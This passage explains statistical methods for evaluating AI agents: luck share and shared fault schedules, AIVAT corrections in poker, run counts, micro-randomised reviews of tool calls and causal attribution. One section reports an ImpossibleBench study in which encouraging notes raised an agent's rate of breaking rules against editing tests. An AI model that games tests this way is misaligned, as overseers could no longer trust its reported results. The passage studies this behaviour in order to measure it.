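Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method's most demanding requirement is a correct model of everything relevant in the environment. Their model of one short stretch of road has about 120,000 states. They hope that realistic simulators will make such models more common, but for an agent that browses the web or edits a large body of code, nobody can currently list the states, let alone the probabilities. The method also needs the agent's policy in a form that fits the model, which is difficult to produce when the policy is a neural network. It also treats other people's decisions as random events.

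Evaluators can still estimate a minimum for agency by running very different policies on the same tasks. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the scores quoted above range from 10% for DeepSeek R1 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. Average agency across the tasks is therefore at least about 0.44, although taking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores will overstate the range somewhat. By this measure, an agent's choices matter a great deal on these tasks, even though an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

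If every agent fails a task, the task may be impossible or the agents may all share a weakness, and the failures alone don't show which. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers supply a program that solves each task automatically, which would show that the task is possible. If that program succeeds and an agent that does nothing fails, the result can depend entirely on what the agent does.

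## Separating chance from policy in repeated runs

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Six agent configurations each attempted the benchmark ten times, and single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model always pick the most likely next word. Someone who runs two agents once each can easily mistake variation of this size for a difference in ability.

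*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the model's random choice of words, tool errors, and slow or unstable responses from outside services as sources of variation, and notes that evaluations usually don't quantify them. Grading also adds variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, a language model graded the same runs three times. The success rate's standard deviation was 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the researchers repeated the runs instead of just regrading them. Three repetitions are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but some of an agent's apparent inconsistency evidently comes from its judge.

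### The luck share

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, divides the randomness in a run into two independent parts. One is the *schedule*, the set of random draws that the environment makes, such as which tool calls fail. The other is the agent's own sampling of actions. By the law of total variance, the variance of an agent's score *R* on a task is then

Var(*R*) = Var(E[*R* | schedule]) + E[Var(*R* | schedule)]

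The first term measures how much the agent's average score changes from one schedule to another. The second measures how much the score still varies, on average, when the schedule stays the same. The *luck share*, λ, is the first term divided by the total.

Suppose a task has two equally likely schedules, one in which the booking system works and one in which it keeps failing. Agent C succeeds 90% of the time on the first and 30% on the second. Its overall success rate is 0.6, so a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each schedule's success rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the variance due to the schedule is 0.3² = 0.09. The remaining variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The luck share is the schedule's fraction of the total variance, 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

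The other 62.5% should not be called skill, because it includes chance in the agent's own sampling. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.6 under every schedule has a luck share of zero, even though only this chance separates its successes from its failures. The remainder also includes interactions between the agent and the environment. For example, if an agent sometimes retries a failed call and sometimes gives up, a failed run required both the fault and the decision to give up.

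The variation attributed to the fault schedule also depends on the agent's policy. An agent that gives up after every fault and otherwise always succeeds has a luck share of 1, although an agent that retried might have succeeded every time. The luck share describes how one agent's scores vary, so a high value doesn't show that a better agent would also have failed. To find that out, the overseer still has to compare the agent with an alternative.

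### Estimating it

Estimating the luck share requires several runs on each of several schedules. Sakib used eight schedules and eight runs per schedule for each of 16 tasks. The variance of the eight schedule averages overestimates the schedule's contribution, because averages of eight runs differ by chance even if the schedule has no effect. With a success rate of 0.6, chance alone would give them a variance of 0.24/8 = 0.03. Sakib therefore subtracted the average variance within schedules, divided by eight, and replaced negative results with zero. Because of this replacement, the estimated luck share averages about 0.03 when the true value is zero.

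What counts as the same schedule is also not obvious when the agent acts differently in two runs. If the schedule makes the third tool call fail, one extra call early on moves the fault to a different operation. Sakib instead ties each random draw to an event, identified by the tool, the record it acts on and how many times the agent has already used that tool on that record. If the first attempt to read order 17 fails in one run, it fails in every run on that schedule where the agent tries it, whether that is the second call or the ninth. An agent can't get a new draw by rewording a request. Runs on one schedule can still diverge, because the effect of a rate limit or an outage depends on what the agent did earlier.

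The luck share is also the correlation between the scores of two runs that have only their schedule in common. The same reasoning works for other sources of randomness. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied why some training runs fail when others with the same settings succeed. They started pairs of runs with the same initial network and early experience, but kept all other randomness independent. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so the starting conditions explained little of the variance.

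### Comparing agents on shared schedules

Suppose agent D succeeds at the same task 80% of the time when the booking system works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. C is better than D by 0.1 on either schedule. If each agent gets its own randomly drawn schedule, the variance of the difference between a run by C and a run by D is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and many comparisons will mostly reflect which agent got the working system. If both get the same schedule, the variance is

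Var(*C* − *D*) = Var(*C*) + Var(*D*) − 2 Cov(*C*, *D*) = 0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.31

The schedule raises or lowers both success rates by 0.3, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Statisticians call sharing a schedule in this way *common random numbers*, and Sakib traces the technique to work from 1953. For two runs of the same agent, the covariance is exactly the schedule's part of the variance, so sharing a schedule multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − λ. With C's luck share of 0.375, an evaluator using separate schedules would need 1.6 times as many comparisons to get the same precision.

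Sharing schedules between two different agents cancels only the effect that the schedule has on both. If D relied on a backup system and had the opposite pattern, with 20% on the first schedule and 80% on the second, the covariance would be −0.09 and sharing schedules would raise the variance to 0.67. Most faults presumably make a task harder for every agent, so sharing schedules should usually lower the variance.

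Sharing a schedule makes the estimate of a single agent's average worse. Eight runs by C on eight separate schedules give an average with a variance of 0.24/8 = 0.03. Eight runs on one schedule give 0.09 + 0.15/8, or about 0.11, because all eight have the same good or bad luck. In general, *G* runs on one schedule are worth

*G* / (1 + (*G* − 1)λ)

runs on separate schedules. For C, eight are worth 2.2, and no number of runs on one schedule is worth more than 1/λ, or about 2.7. The solution is to draw a new schedule for each repetition and give every agent the same set of schedules.

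Reusing one schedule also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts. With a new schedule each time, C succeeds on all five attempts with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If all five attempts share one randomly drawn schedule, the probability is (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2, or about 30%. A benchmark that resets to the same state before every attempt can therefore overstate an agent's reliability.

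### Shared luck in training

Sakib tested shared schedules as a way to train agents in a simulated back office. The agent had 13 tools, mostly for reading and changing records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. A customer might ask to cancel an order and get a refund, for example. A program then checked every field of the final records. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, a rate limit, an out-of-date record or a truncated list. About three quarters of runs had at least one fault.

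The agent was Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Its luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. Perhaps training made its behaviour more consistent, so that faults explained more of the remaining variation. Sakib set the mix of faults so that the luck share would be appreciable, so these values are not estimates for agents in general. An earlier version of the simulator gave a luck share of only 0.03. It tied faults to call numbers and had other defects, including a tool that rejected numeric postal codes.

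The training method has the model attempt a task eight times and reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. When every attempt meets different faults, the method may reinforce lucky attempts instead of good ones. Sakib's second condition shows this most clearly. It had no tool faults, but the grader marked 10% of successful runs as failures. If all eight attempts are correct and the errors are independent, the probability of a spurious difference in score is 1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸, or 57%. Sakib observed one in 55.8% of such groups. When only one of the correct attempts is marked as a failure, the method penalises it about seven times as strongly as it rewards each of the others. When the eight attempts shared an error schedule, the grader's error affected all of them or none, so no spurious differences occurred.

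For each condition, Sakib trained three pairs of models, one of each pair with shared schedules and the other with separate ones.

| Condition | Final success, shared | Final success, separate | Difference in average success during training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 66.8% | 61.8% | +0.037 (−0.004 to 0.078) |
| False failures | 89.4% | 88.0% | +0.003 (−0.029 to 0.033) |

Before most of the training, Sakib had registered a criterion requiring the difference in the last column to average at least 0.03 and be positive in all three pairs. Neither condition met it. With tool faults, the average was high enough, but one pair had a difference of −0.002. The gain in final success with tool faults was positive in every pair but ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points, so three pairs give only a rough idea of its size. Sakib discloses that one run had finished before the registration.

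The results may be weak because a shared schedule can make all eight attempts fail, or all succeed. With tool faults, 52 to 54% of the groups with shared schedules had identical scores, compared with about 13% of groups without them, and the method learns nothing from such a group. Sakib also proves that less noisy comparisons can produce noisier updates to the model. In one constructed example, the variance of the comparisons falls by 9% while that of the updates more than doubles. In the trained models Sakib examined, however, shared schedules reduced the variance of the updates, by 40 to 63% with tool faults. These complications affect learning, but an evaluator who only wants to know which agent scores higher need only consider the variance of the comparison.

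### Subtracting luck from each game

An evaluator can't always control the schedule of chance events. For example, a human poker player who had to play the same cards again might recognise them. But if the evaluator can observe the chance events and knows how likely each was, they can estimate how much luck affected the agent's score and subtract that amount.

The general technique is a *control variate*. Let *X* be the agent's score and *W* a measure of its luck, such as the strength of the cards it received, with a known average E[*W*]. The adjusted score is

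*X* − *c*(*W* − E[*W*])

The subtracted term averages zero, so the adjustment doesn't change the expected score, whatever the constant *c* is. The variance is smallest when *c* = Cov(*X*, *W*)/Var(*W*), which leaves a fraction 1 − *r*² of the original variance, where *r* is the correlation between score and luck. With a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains.

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, makes such a correction at every chance event in a game. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, use a simplified form:

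*Y* = *X* + Σₕ [ Σₐ *p*ₕ(*a*) *v*(*h*, *a*) − *v*(*h*, *a*ₕ) ]

Here *h* is a point in the game where a random event happens, *p*ₕ(*a*) is the probability of result *a*, and *a*ₕ is the result that occurred. The function *v* estimates how much the agent will win from the resulting position. Each bracket is the agent's estimated winnings before the event minus its estimated winnings after it, so good luck lowers the score and bad luck raises it.

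Suppose a player gets a king, queen or jack with equal probability and then plays a hand for chips. The evaluator estimates that a king is worth 2 chips, a queen 0 and a jack −2, so the average value before the deal is 0.

| Card | Estimated value | Correction | Chips won | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jack | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both the chips and the adjusted scores average 2/3 of a chip per hand, but the adjustment reduces the variance from 4.2 to 0.2. If the evaluator has the values backwards, with −2 for a king and 2 for a jack, the adjusted scores are 5, 1 and −4. These still average 2/3, but their variance is 13.6. The corrections always average zero over the three cards, so a poor value estimate makes the result noisier without biasing it.

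*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) applies the correction to the agent's own random choices as well as to the cards. Good poker players randomise, for example by bluffing some of the time, and a bluff may happen to come at a good moment. If the evaluator knows the probabilities of the agent's actions, AIVAT treats that timing as luck too, so the adjusted score reflects the agent's policy more than the particular choices it happened to make. AIVAT also averages over the other cards the agent could have held. The opponent can't see the agent's cards, so they would have acted with the same probabilities whichever ones it had. AIVAT doesn't correct for the decisions of an opponent whose strategy is unknown.

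Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to 44,852 games between the poker program DeepStack and 33 professionals. They measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet used as poker's unit of account. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 per game on chips alone and 486 ± 40 after the correction (95% intervals). They report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so 44 times fewer games give the same precision. Eleven professionals finished all 3,000 of their games. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead was statistically significant against all but one. One of the eleven had finished slightly ahead on chips, with DeepStack at −87 ± 753, but the corrected figure was 411 ± 138 in DeepStack's favour.

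In a separate series of 28 tournaments, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. Its estimated probability of winning a tournament was 0.5 ± 0.2 from the results alone but 0.59 ± 0.018 with AIVAT, so luck had hidden a real advantage.

Li and colleagues analysed 71,439 hands played by 15 poker agents based on language models. The AIVAT correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's winnings to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. That ratio depends on an approximate confidence interval, which missed the true value in about 12% of resampled sequences of corrected scores instead of the intended 5%. With an exact interval, the ratio was only 1.37. The exact interval has to allow for the largest possible win or loss in a hand, which is 200 big blinds before correction, so it requires at least 4 × 200 × ln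 40, or about 2,950 hands, however small the variance is.

The same correction could work for tool faults in a simulator, where the developer sets the probability of each fault. It can't be used on a live website if nobody knows how often the site fails.

### Badly chosen value estimates

AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if its value estimate doesn't depend on the luck it is meant to correct. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed how badly it can fail otherwise. They fitted a value function to 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals, choosing it to make the adjusted scores for those same hands vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, when even 0.1 would be an immense win rate. They can't all have won, because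 one player's winnings are another's losses.

Kim and Sandholm then fitted value functions to produce a chosen conclusion. The functions had so many adjustable values that they could make each player either a highly significant winner or a highly significant loser. They know of no published evaluation that made this mistake, and they recommend finalizing the value function before seeing the data. Li and colleagues let the value function learn during an evaluation, but only from earlier games, so that no game influences its own correction.

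A value function trained on separate hands can still be poor. When Kim and Sandholm trained one on a small sample of other hands, the standard error of Pluribus's result rose from 88 for the raw scores to 99. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain lowered it to 75, though the weighting may introduce some bias. They report a 43% saving in hands relative to their unweighted version, but the saving relative to the raw scores is about 27%. Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards, because they didn't know Pluribus's action probabilities. Pluribus's creators knew them, and their AIVAT estimate had a standard error of 25. It put Pluribus 48 ahead per hand, although the program had lost 70 per hand in chips.

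### How many runs are enough

Without such corrections, the number of runs needed to tell two agents apart depends mainly on how close their success rates are. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with every run independent, each agent needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist.

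| Success rates | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 30% and 5% | 33 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 80% and 78% | about 6,500 |
| 80% and 79% | about 25,600 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The first row shows the rates from support agent B's queue, with and without the agent. The third shows those from agent A's queue, where the earlier samples of 100 tickets were far too small. The last row could describe two agents, one that deletes a customer's data in 2 of every 1,000 runs and another that does so in 1 of every 1,000. An ordinary test would almost never reveal that the first is twice as dangerous.

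Shared schedules reduce the number of runs needed. The second row has the overall success rates of agents C and D. Shared schedules lower the variance of the difference between these rates from 0.49 to 0.31, so each agent would need 244 runs instead of 385.

Repeating a fixed benchmark also helps, because both agents then face tasks of the same difficulty. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the SWE-bench Verified experiment to estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The standard deviation of 1.5 points quoted earlier gives the same answers, since 7.85 × 2 × 1.5²/2² is 8.8 and halving the difference quadruples the result. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts per agent, and the conclusion applies only to those 500 tasks.

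All these numbers are valid only if the evaluator decides how many runs to do before seeing any results. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 evaluations of an agent with no real advantage or disadvantage. An observer computed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. In 61% of the evaluations, the observer wrongly reported a difference, typically after about 59 hands. Intervals designed for continuous checking reduce this problem. Li and colleagues used an approximate one, which gave a false result in 10% of the evaluations over 5,000 hands. When they added a true advantage of 0.2 big blinds per hand, it detected the advantage every time, after a median of 173 hands.

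## Randomised interventions inside a run

Repeated runs show how often an agent succeeds, but not which of its decisions affected the outcome. An agent handling retail orders may look up the customer, read two orders, cancel one and change the other, and its success rate would be the same whichever step made the difference. Trials that randomise whole tasks or sessions, such as the ones Arena uses to rank AI agents, can't isolate the effect of individual decisions either.

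Comparing runs in which the agent happened to take a step with runs in which it did not can be misleading, because something in the situation led the agent to take the step. Suppose an agent double-checks an order before changing it in 80 of 100 difficult cases and 20 of 100 easy ones. Double-checking raises its success rate from 40% to 50% in difficult cases and from 90% to 95% in easy ones. The 100 runs with a double-check then produce 40 + 19 = 59 successes, and the 100 runs without one produce 8 + 72 = 80. Double-checking therefore appears to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points, even though it helps in both kinds of case. Comparing similar cases may not remove this confounding, because the agent may have reacted to a detail in a long conversation that nobody labelled.

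Finding an error in the log of a failed run doesn't establish that the error caused the failure, because agents often repair their own mistakes, and a repaired error may only have added a few steps. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. In one run, for example, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and went back to the airline's page. Because the data are observational, they can't show how much recovering from an error improves the chance of success. Agents may recover more often on easy tasks.

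### A coin toss at each decision

Health researchers faced a similar problem with phone apps that send people advice several times a day. They developed the *micro-randomised trial*, in which software decides at random, at each of many moments, whether to intervene. Qian, Walton and colleagues explain the design in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), using the example of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks to inactive adults. The app never sent a suggestion while someone was driving, so those moments were excluded from randomisation.

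Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, used the same trial to estimate how a suggestion affects a result measured weeks later. This is closer to the case of an agent whose success is known only at the end. The 37 participants each had 210 decision points over six weeks. The estimated effect of one suggestion in the first five weeks was an increase of 69 steps in the average daily count in the sixth (95% interval −107 to 245). Qian concludes that early suggestions had larger effects than late ones, but the intervals for the first suggestion's effect and for the later decline in effect both include zero.

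*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to AI agents. In two of its three experiments, the intervention is a review of a tool call, such as a request to cancel an order. The software running the agent first records each proposed call and everything that has happened so far. It then tosses a fair coin. On heads, a second model reviews the call before it takes effect, and on tails the software carries it out directly. The agent continues in either case, and the software tosses a new coin at the next proposed call. A program scores the final result.

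The coin flip comes after the agent proposes a call, so the agent proposed the same kind of call in both groups being compared. Whatever led to the proposal, recorded or not, is equally likely in either group. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or a replay of a recorded run.

### Two blips and a policy gain

Let *H*ₜ be the history at decision *t*, including the proposed action, and let *Y* be the final outcome. *Y*ₜ(1; π) is the outcome if the software intervenes at this decision and follows the rule π for all later interventions, and *Y*ₜ(0; π) is the outcome if it does not intervene now but follows the same rule later. The *blip effect* is the expected difference between them:

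*b*(*h*; π) = E[*Y*ₜ(1; π) − *Y*ₜ(0; π) | *H*ₜ = *h*]

Sawarni and colleagues estimate it under two rules. In the blip with randomised continuation, the software keeps tossing coins after this decision. In the blip with no later intervention, it leaves the agent alone for the rest of the run. They also estimate the *policy gain*, which compares a rule applied throughout the run with never intervening. If *V*(π) is the expected outcome under rule π, and π_G reviews every decision in a group *G*, such as all order cancellations, then

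Δ(*G*) = *V*(π_G) − *V*(never intervene)

The three can differ even in a simple case. Suppose an agent proposes two calls that rely on the same wrong order number, and a reviewer who sees either call permanently corrects the number. The run succeeds with probability 0.9 if at least one call is reviewed and 0.5 if neither is.

| Effect | Success with | Success without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
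| Reviewing the first call, coin toss at the second | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reviewing the first call, no later review | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reviewing both calls instead of neither | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With randomised continuation, a later review often rescues a run that missed the first one, which makes the first review look less valuable. Qian points out that such effects depend on how often the trial intervenes. If the software reviewed the second call 90% of the time, the first difference would shrink to 0.04. The last row shows that blips can't simply be added together, because the second review contributes nothing after the first.

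### Estimating the blip with randomised continuation

The coin makes this estimate straightforward. One could subtract the success rate after unreviewed calls from the success rate after reviewed ones. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by also using a model that predicts the outcome from the history. Let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be its predictions with and without a review, *e* the known probability of a review, and *A* equal to 1 if a review took place and 0 if not. Each decision gets the score

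*D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀ + (*A*/*e*)(*Y* − *m*₁) − ((1 − *A*)/(1 − *e*))(*Y* − *m*₀)

The score *D* is the predicted effect plus a correction for the prediction's error. The correction divides that error by the probability of what happened, so that each observed decision also represents those that went the other way. The average of *D* over a group is the estimated blip. Statisticians call this method *augmented inverse probability weighting*.

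Suppose agents propose 200 cancellations, each in a separate run. The coin sends 100 to review, and the model's predicted probability of success is 0.7 after a review and 0.5 otherwise. With *e* = 0.5, a reviewed call in a successful run scores 0.2 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.8. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| | Successful runs | Score each | Failed runs | Score each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
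| Reviewed | 75 | 0.8 | 25 | −1.2 |
| Not reviewed | 65 | −0.8 | 35 | 1.2 |

The average is (60 − 30 − 52 + 42)/200 = 0.10, which equals the plain difference between 75% and 65%. The model had predicted an effect of 0.20, but its error did not bias the estimate. As with the value estimates in poker, poor predictions only add noise as long as the model learns from other runs, which Sawarni and colleagues ensure. With only 200 calls, the 95% interval is wide, running from about −0.03 to 0.23.

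### Removing the effect of later reviews

The blip with no later intervention is harder to estimate because few runs have no later reviews. If ten more calls follow and a coin flip decides whether each is reviewed, only 1 run in 1,024 has no later reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a *structural nested mean model*, a formula for the effect of each intervention given the history, and fit it by *g-estimation*. They adapt the procedure from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020).

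The formula assumes that the blip is a weighted sum of features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposes and whether an earlier call returned an error. For τ-bench Retail, it has 24 features, with separate weights for four phases of a run. Working backwards, the procedure first estimates the effects of the latest interventions and subtracts them from the outcomes of the runs where they took place. It then compares the adjusted outcomes after earlier reviewed calls with those after earlier unreviewed calls. It chooses the weights so that the coin toss no longer predicts what remains of the outcome after the current intervention's effect is also subtracted.

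In the example with two calls, the second review raises average success by 0.4 if nobody reviewed the first call and has no effect otherwise. Half of the runs with an unreviewed first call have a second review. Subtracting 0.4 from the outcome of each run in that half lowers the average for all runs with an unreviewed first call from 0.7 to 0.5. The average for runs with a first review stays at 0.9, so the estimated blip for the first review is 0.4, which is correct.

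Now suppose the formula leaves out whether a review has already happened. It then gives any second review the average effect of 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from half the runs in each group lowers the averages to 0.8 and 0.6, so the estimated blip is 0.2, half its true value. More data would not fix this. The randomised-continuation estimate avoids this error because it doesn't subtract later effects.

To estimate the value of a rule, Sawarni and colleagues start from the average outcome under coin tossing. They add the blip wherever the rule would have intervened and the coin did not, and subtract it in the opposite case:

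*V*(π) = E[*Y* + Σₜ (π(*H*ₜ) − *A*ₜ) *b*(*H*ₜ; π)]

In the example, average success under coin tossing is 0.8. A quarter of runs have no review at all, and reviewing the second call would have added 0.4 to their chance of success, so average success with both calls reviewed would be 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9. The method can evaluate rules that nobody has tried, provided the formula for the blip is right.

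### Where reviews helped

Sawarni and colleagues tested two small agents, based on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the retail tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted 114 original tasks and 114 variants ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, saw the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

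For GPT-5 nano, reviews raised the estimated chance of success for both calls that read records and calls that changed them. Among individual tools, the 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all reading calls was close to zero, but the 95% interval for looking up account details was above zero.

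This experiment also tested the estimated policy gains against new runs. Sawarni and colleagues ran GPT-5 nano under nine rules, each of which reviewed one type of call, with 456 new runs per rule. The estimated and directly measured gains were positive for all nine rules, and eight of the measured gains fell within the 95% intervals of the estimates. This agreement is encouraging, but the measured gains could easily be off by 6 percentage points in either direction, so the formula could still have moderate errors.

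ToolSandbox, the second benchmark, tests agents on a simulated phone and gives partial credit. Each agent made 3,096 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to the time and calculation tools changed the score by an estimated 1.8 points with randomised continuation (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Among these tools, reviewing calls to the one that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

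The timestamp result is tentative. Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls and did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if no review had any effect, about 2 of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. The timestamp effect has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for 49 tests. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such findings in a new trial with the comparison chosen in advance.

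### Where interventions did harm

A review can also replace a correct call with a wrong one or distract the agent. Sawarni and colleagues say their method can find both helpful and harmful reviews. For a rarely used tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, their intervals are wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction.

The evidence of harm is clearer for a different kind of intervention. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure during a run. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic distinguished failing from successful runs well, with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet on the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA, every version of the intervention lowered the success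 rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the same agent's success rate fell from 47% to 17% or less.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple equation. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without interventions, *r* the share of failures that become successes with them, and *d* the share of successes that become failures:

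change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Intervening helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time (*p*), while *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, only slightly below *p*, so the expected gain was small. In the full test, the better of the two interventions raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

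*r* and *d* can mislead, because an agent's result can change between two runs without any intervention. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would show *r* and *d* of 50% even if the intervention did nothing. The net change does not have this problem. It is a policy gain, measured by comparing whole runs, so it shows that these interventions did harm overall but not at which decisions. Randomising each intervention would help to identify those decisions.

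### Measuring when bad advice works

The same design can measure how vulnerable an agent is to encouragement to break rules. ImpossibleBench gives agents programming problems, some with contradictory tests that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Sawarni and colleagues told an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash not to edit the tests and allowed it to report contradictions instead. After each of the agent's first five failed submissions, a coin toss determined whether it received a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules. In the 1,218 runs they analysed, the outcome was whether a violation was detected.

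| Situation when the note arrived | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed submission | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% passed, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The contrast between the last two rows is fairly clear, but the first two intervals overlap too much to show that the note was more effective late in a run. The coin also assigned only the notes and not the situations, and runs that reach a fifth failure probably include more of the contradictory problems, on which an honest agent can't succeed. The larger effect there could come from the kind of problem rather than the shortage of attempts.

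### Does the blip show which decision was to blame?

Sawarni and colleagues also suggest using blips for attribution. They argue that if an agent fails, the blip at a decision can indicate whether that decision was a key contributor, and that developers could publish a "decision impact score" for each type of action. But the experiment randomises the review and keeps the agent's choice the same in both arms, so the blip depends on the reviewer as much as on the agent.

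Suppose an agent proposes 100 cancellations, of which 10 are wrong. A run succeeds with probability 0.9 after a correct cancellation and 0.1 after a wrong one, so the average success rate without reviews is 0.82.

| What the reviewer does | Average success with review | Blip |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.82 | 0 |
| Corrects half of the wrong calls | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Corrects all of the wrong calls | 0.90 | 0.08 |
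| Corrects all of the wrong calls but spoils 10 correct ones | 0.82 | 0 |

The agent's choices are identical in all four rows, and each wrong call lowers the chance of success by 0.8, so an agent can have chosen badly even when the blip is zero. A positive blip doesn't prove that the agent chose badly, because GPT-6 Luna is a stronger model than the agents it reviewed and may have improved on calls that were adequate.

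The blip gives the effect of the agent's choice only if one knows what the review would replace that choice with. The experimenter can fix the replacement in advance. On heads, for example, the software could always ask the customer to confirm the order number instead of cancelling. The blip would then be the effect of asking instead of cancelling, and reversing its sign would give the effect of the agent's choice to cancel.

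Comparing only the runs in which the reviewer changed the call with all the unreviewed runs would bring the confounding back, because the reviewer changes calls that look wrong. A better design would have the reviewer examine every call and record any correction before the coin toss. The toss would then determine only whether the software applies the correction, and the analyst could compare the agent's choice with a known alternative in exactly the cases where the two differ.

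### Rare histories and broad groups

Almost no two runs of a language model have the same history, so nobody can estimate the blip for one exact history without borrowing information from others. Sawarni and colleagues borrow it by averaging over groups and by assuming a linear formula, whose features they chose by hand. For ToolSandbox, they chose the formula's structure after checking how sparse the data were, and their intervals don't include the uncertainty from that choice. They also note that estimating the blip successfully with randomised continuation wouldn't prove that the formula is right for other rules.

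As with ΔP, an average of zero can hide rescued and spoiled runs that cancel out. The Claude Haiku 5.5 result for reading calls may be a mild example. Narrower groups reveal these differences but contain fewer decisions, so the intervals for rarely used tools are very wide.

The averages also give every decision equal weight, so a run with 20 proposed calls counts 20 times as much as a run with one. Both kinds of blip are averages over situations that agents reached while the software was reviewing about half of their earlier calls. An agent without reviews may make more early mistakes and reach different situations, where a review could help more or less.

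## Counterfactuals for one particular outcome

Suppose a company uses two AI agents, E and F, to check invoices, and it pays a fraudulent invoice that both agents approved. Randomised reviews could show how much such approvals raise the rate of bad payments on average. To determine whether E's approval caused this particular payment, an investigator needs a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different.

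Under the usual legal test, an event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If the payment software requires both approvals, each approval is a but-for cause, because the money would have stayed in the account without it. One outcome can therefore have several but-for causes.

### When one approval is enough

The but-for test fails if either approval alone is enough to release the money and both arrive at the same moment. If we take either one away, the other still releases the payment, so neither is a but-for cause, although nothing else could have released it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

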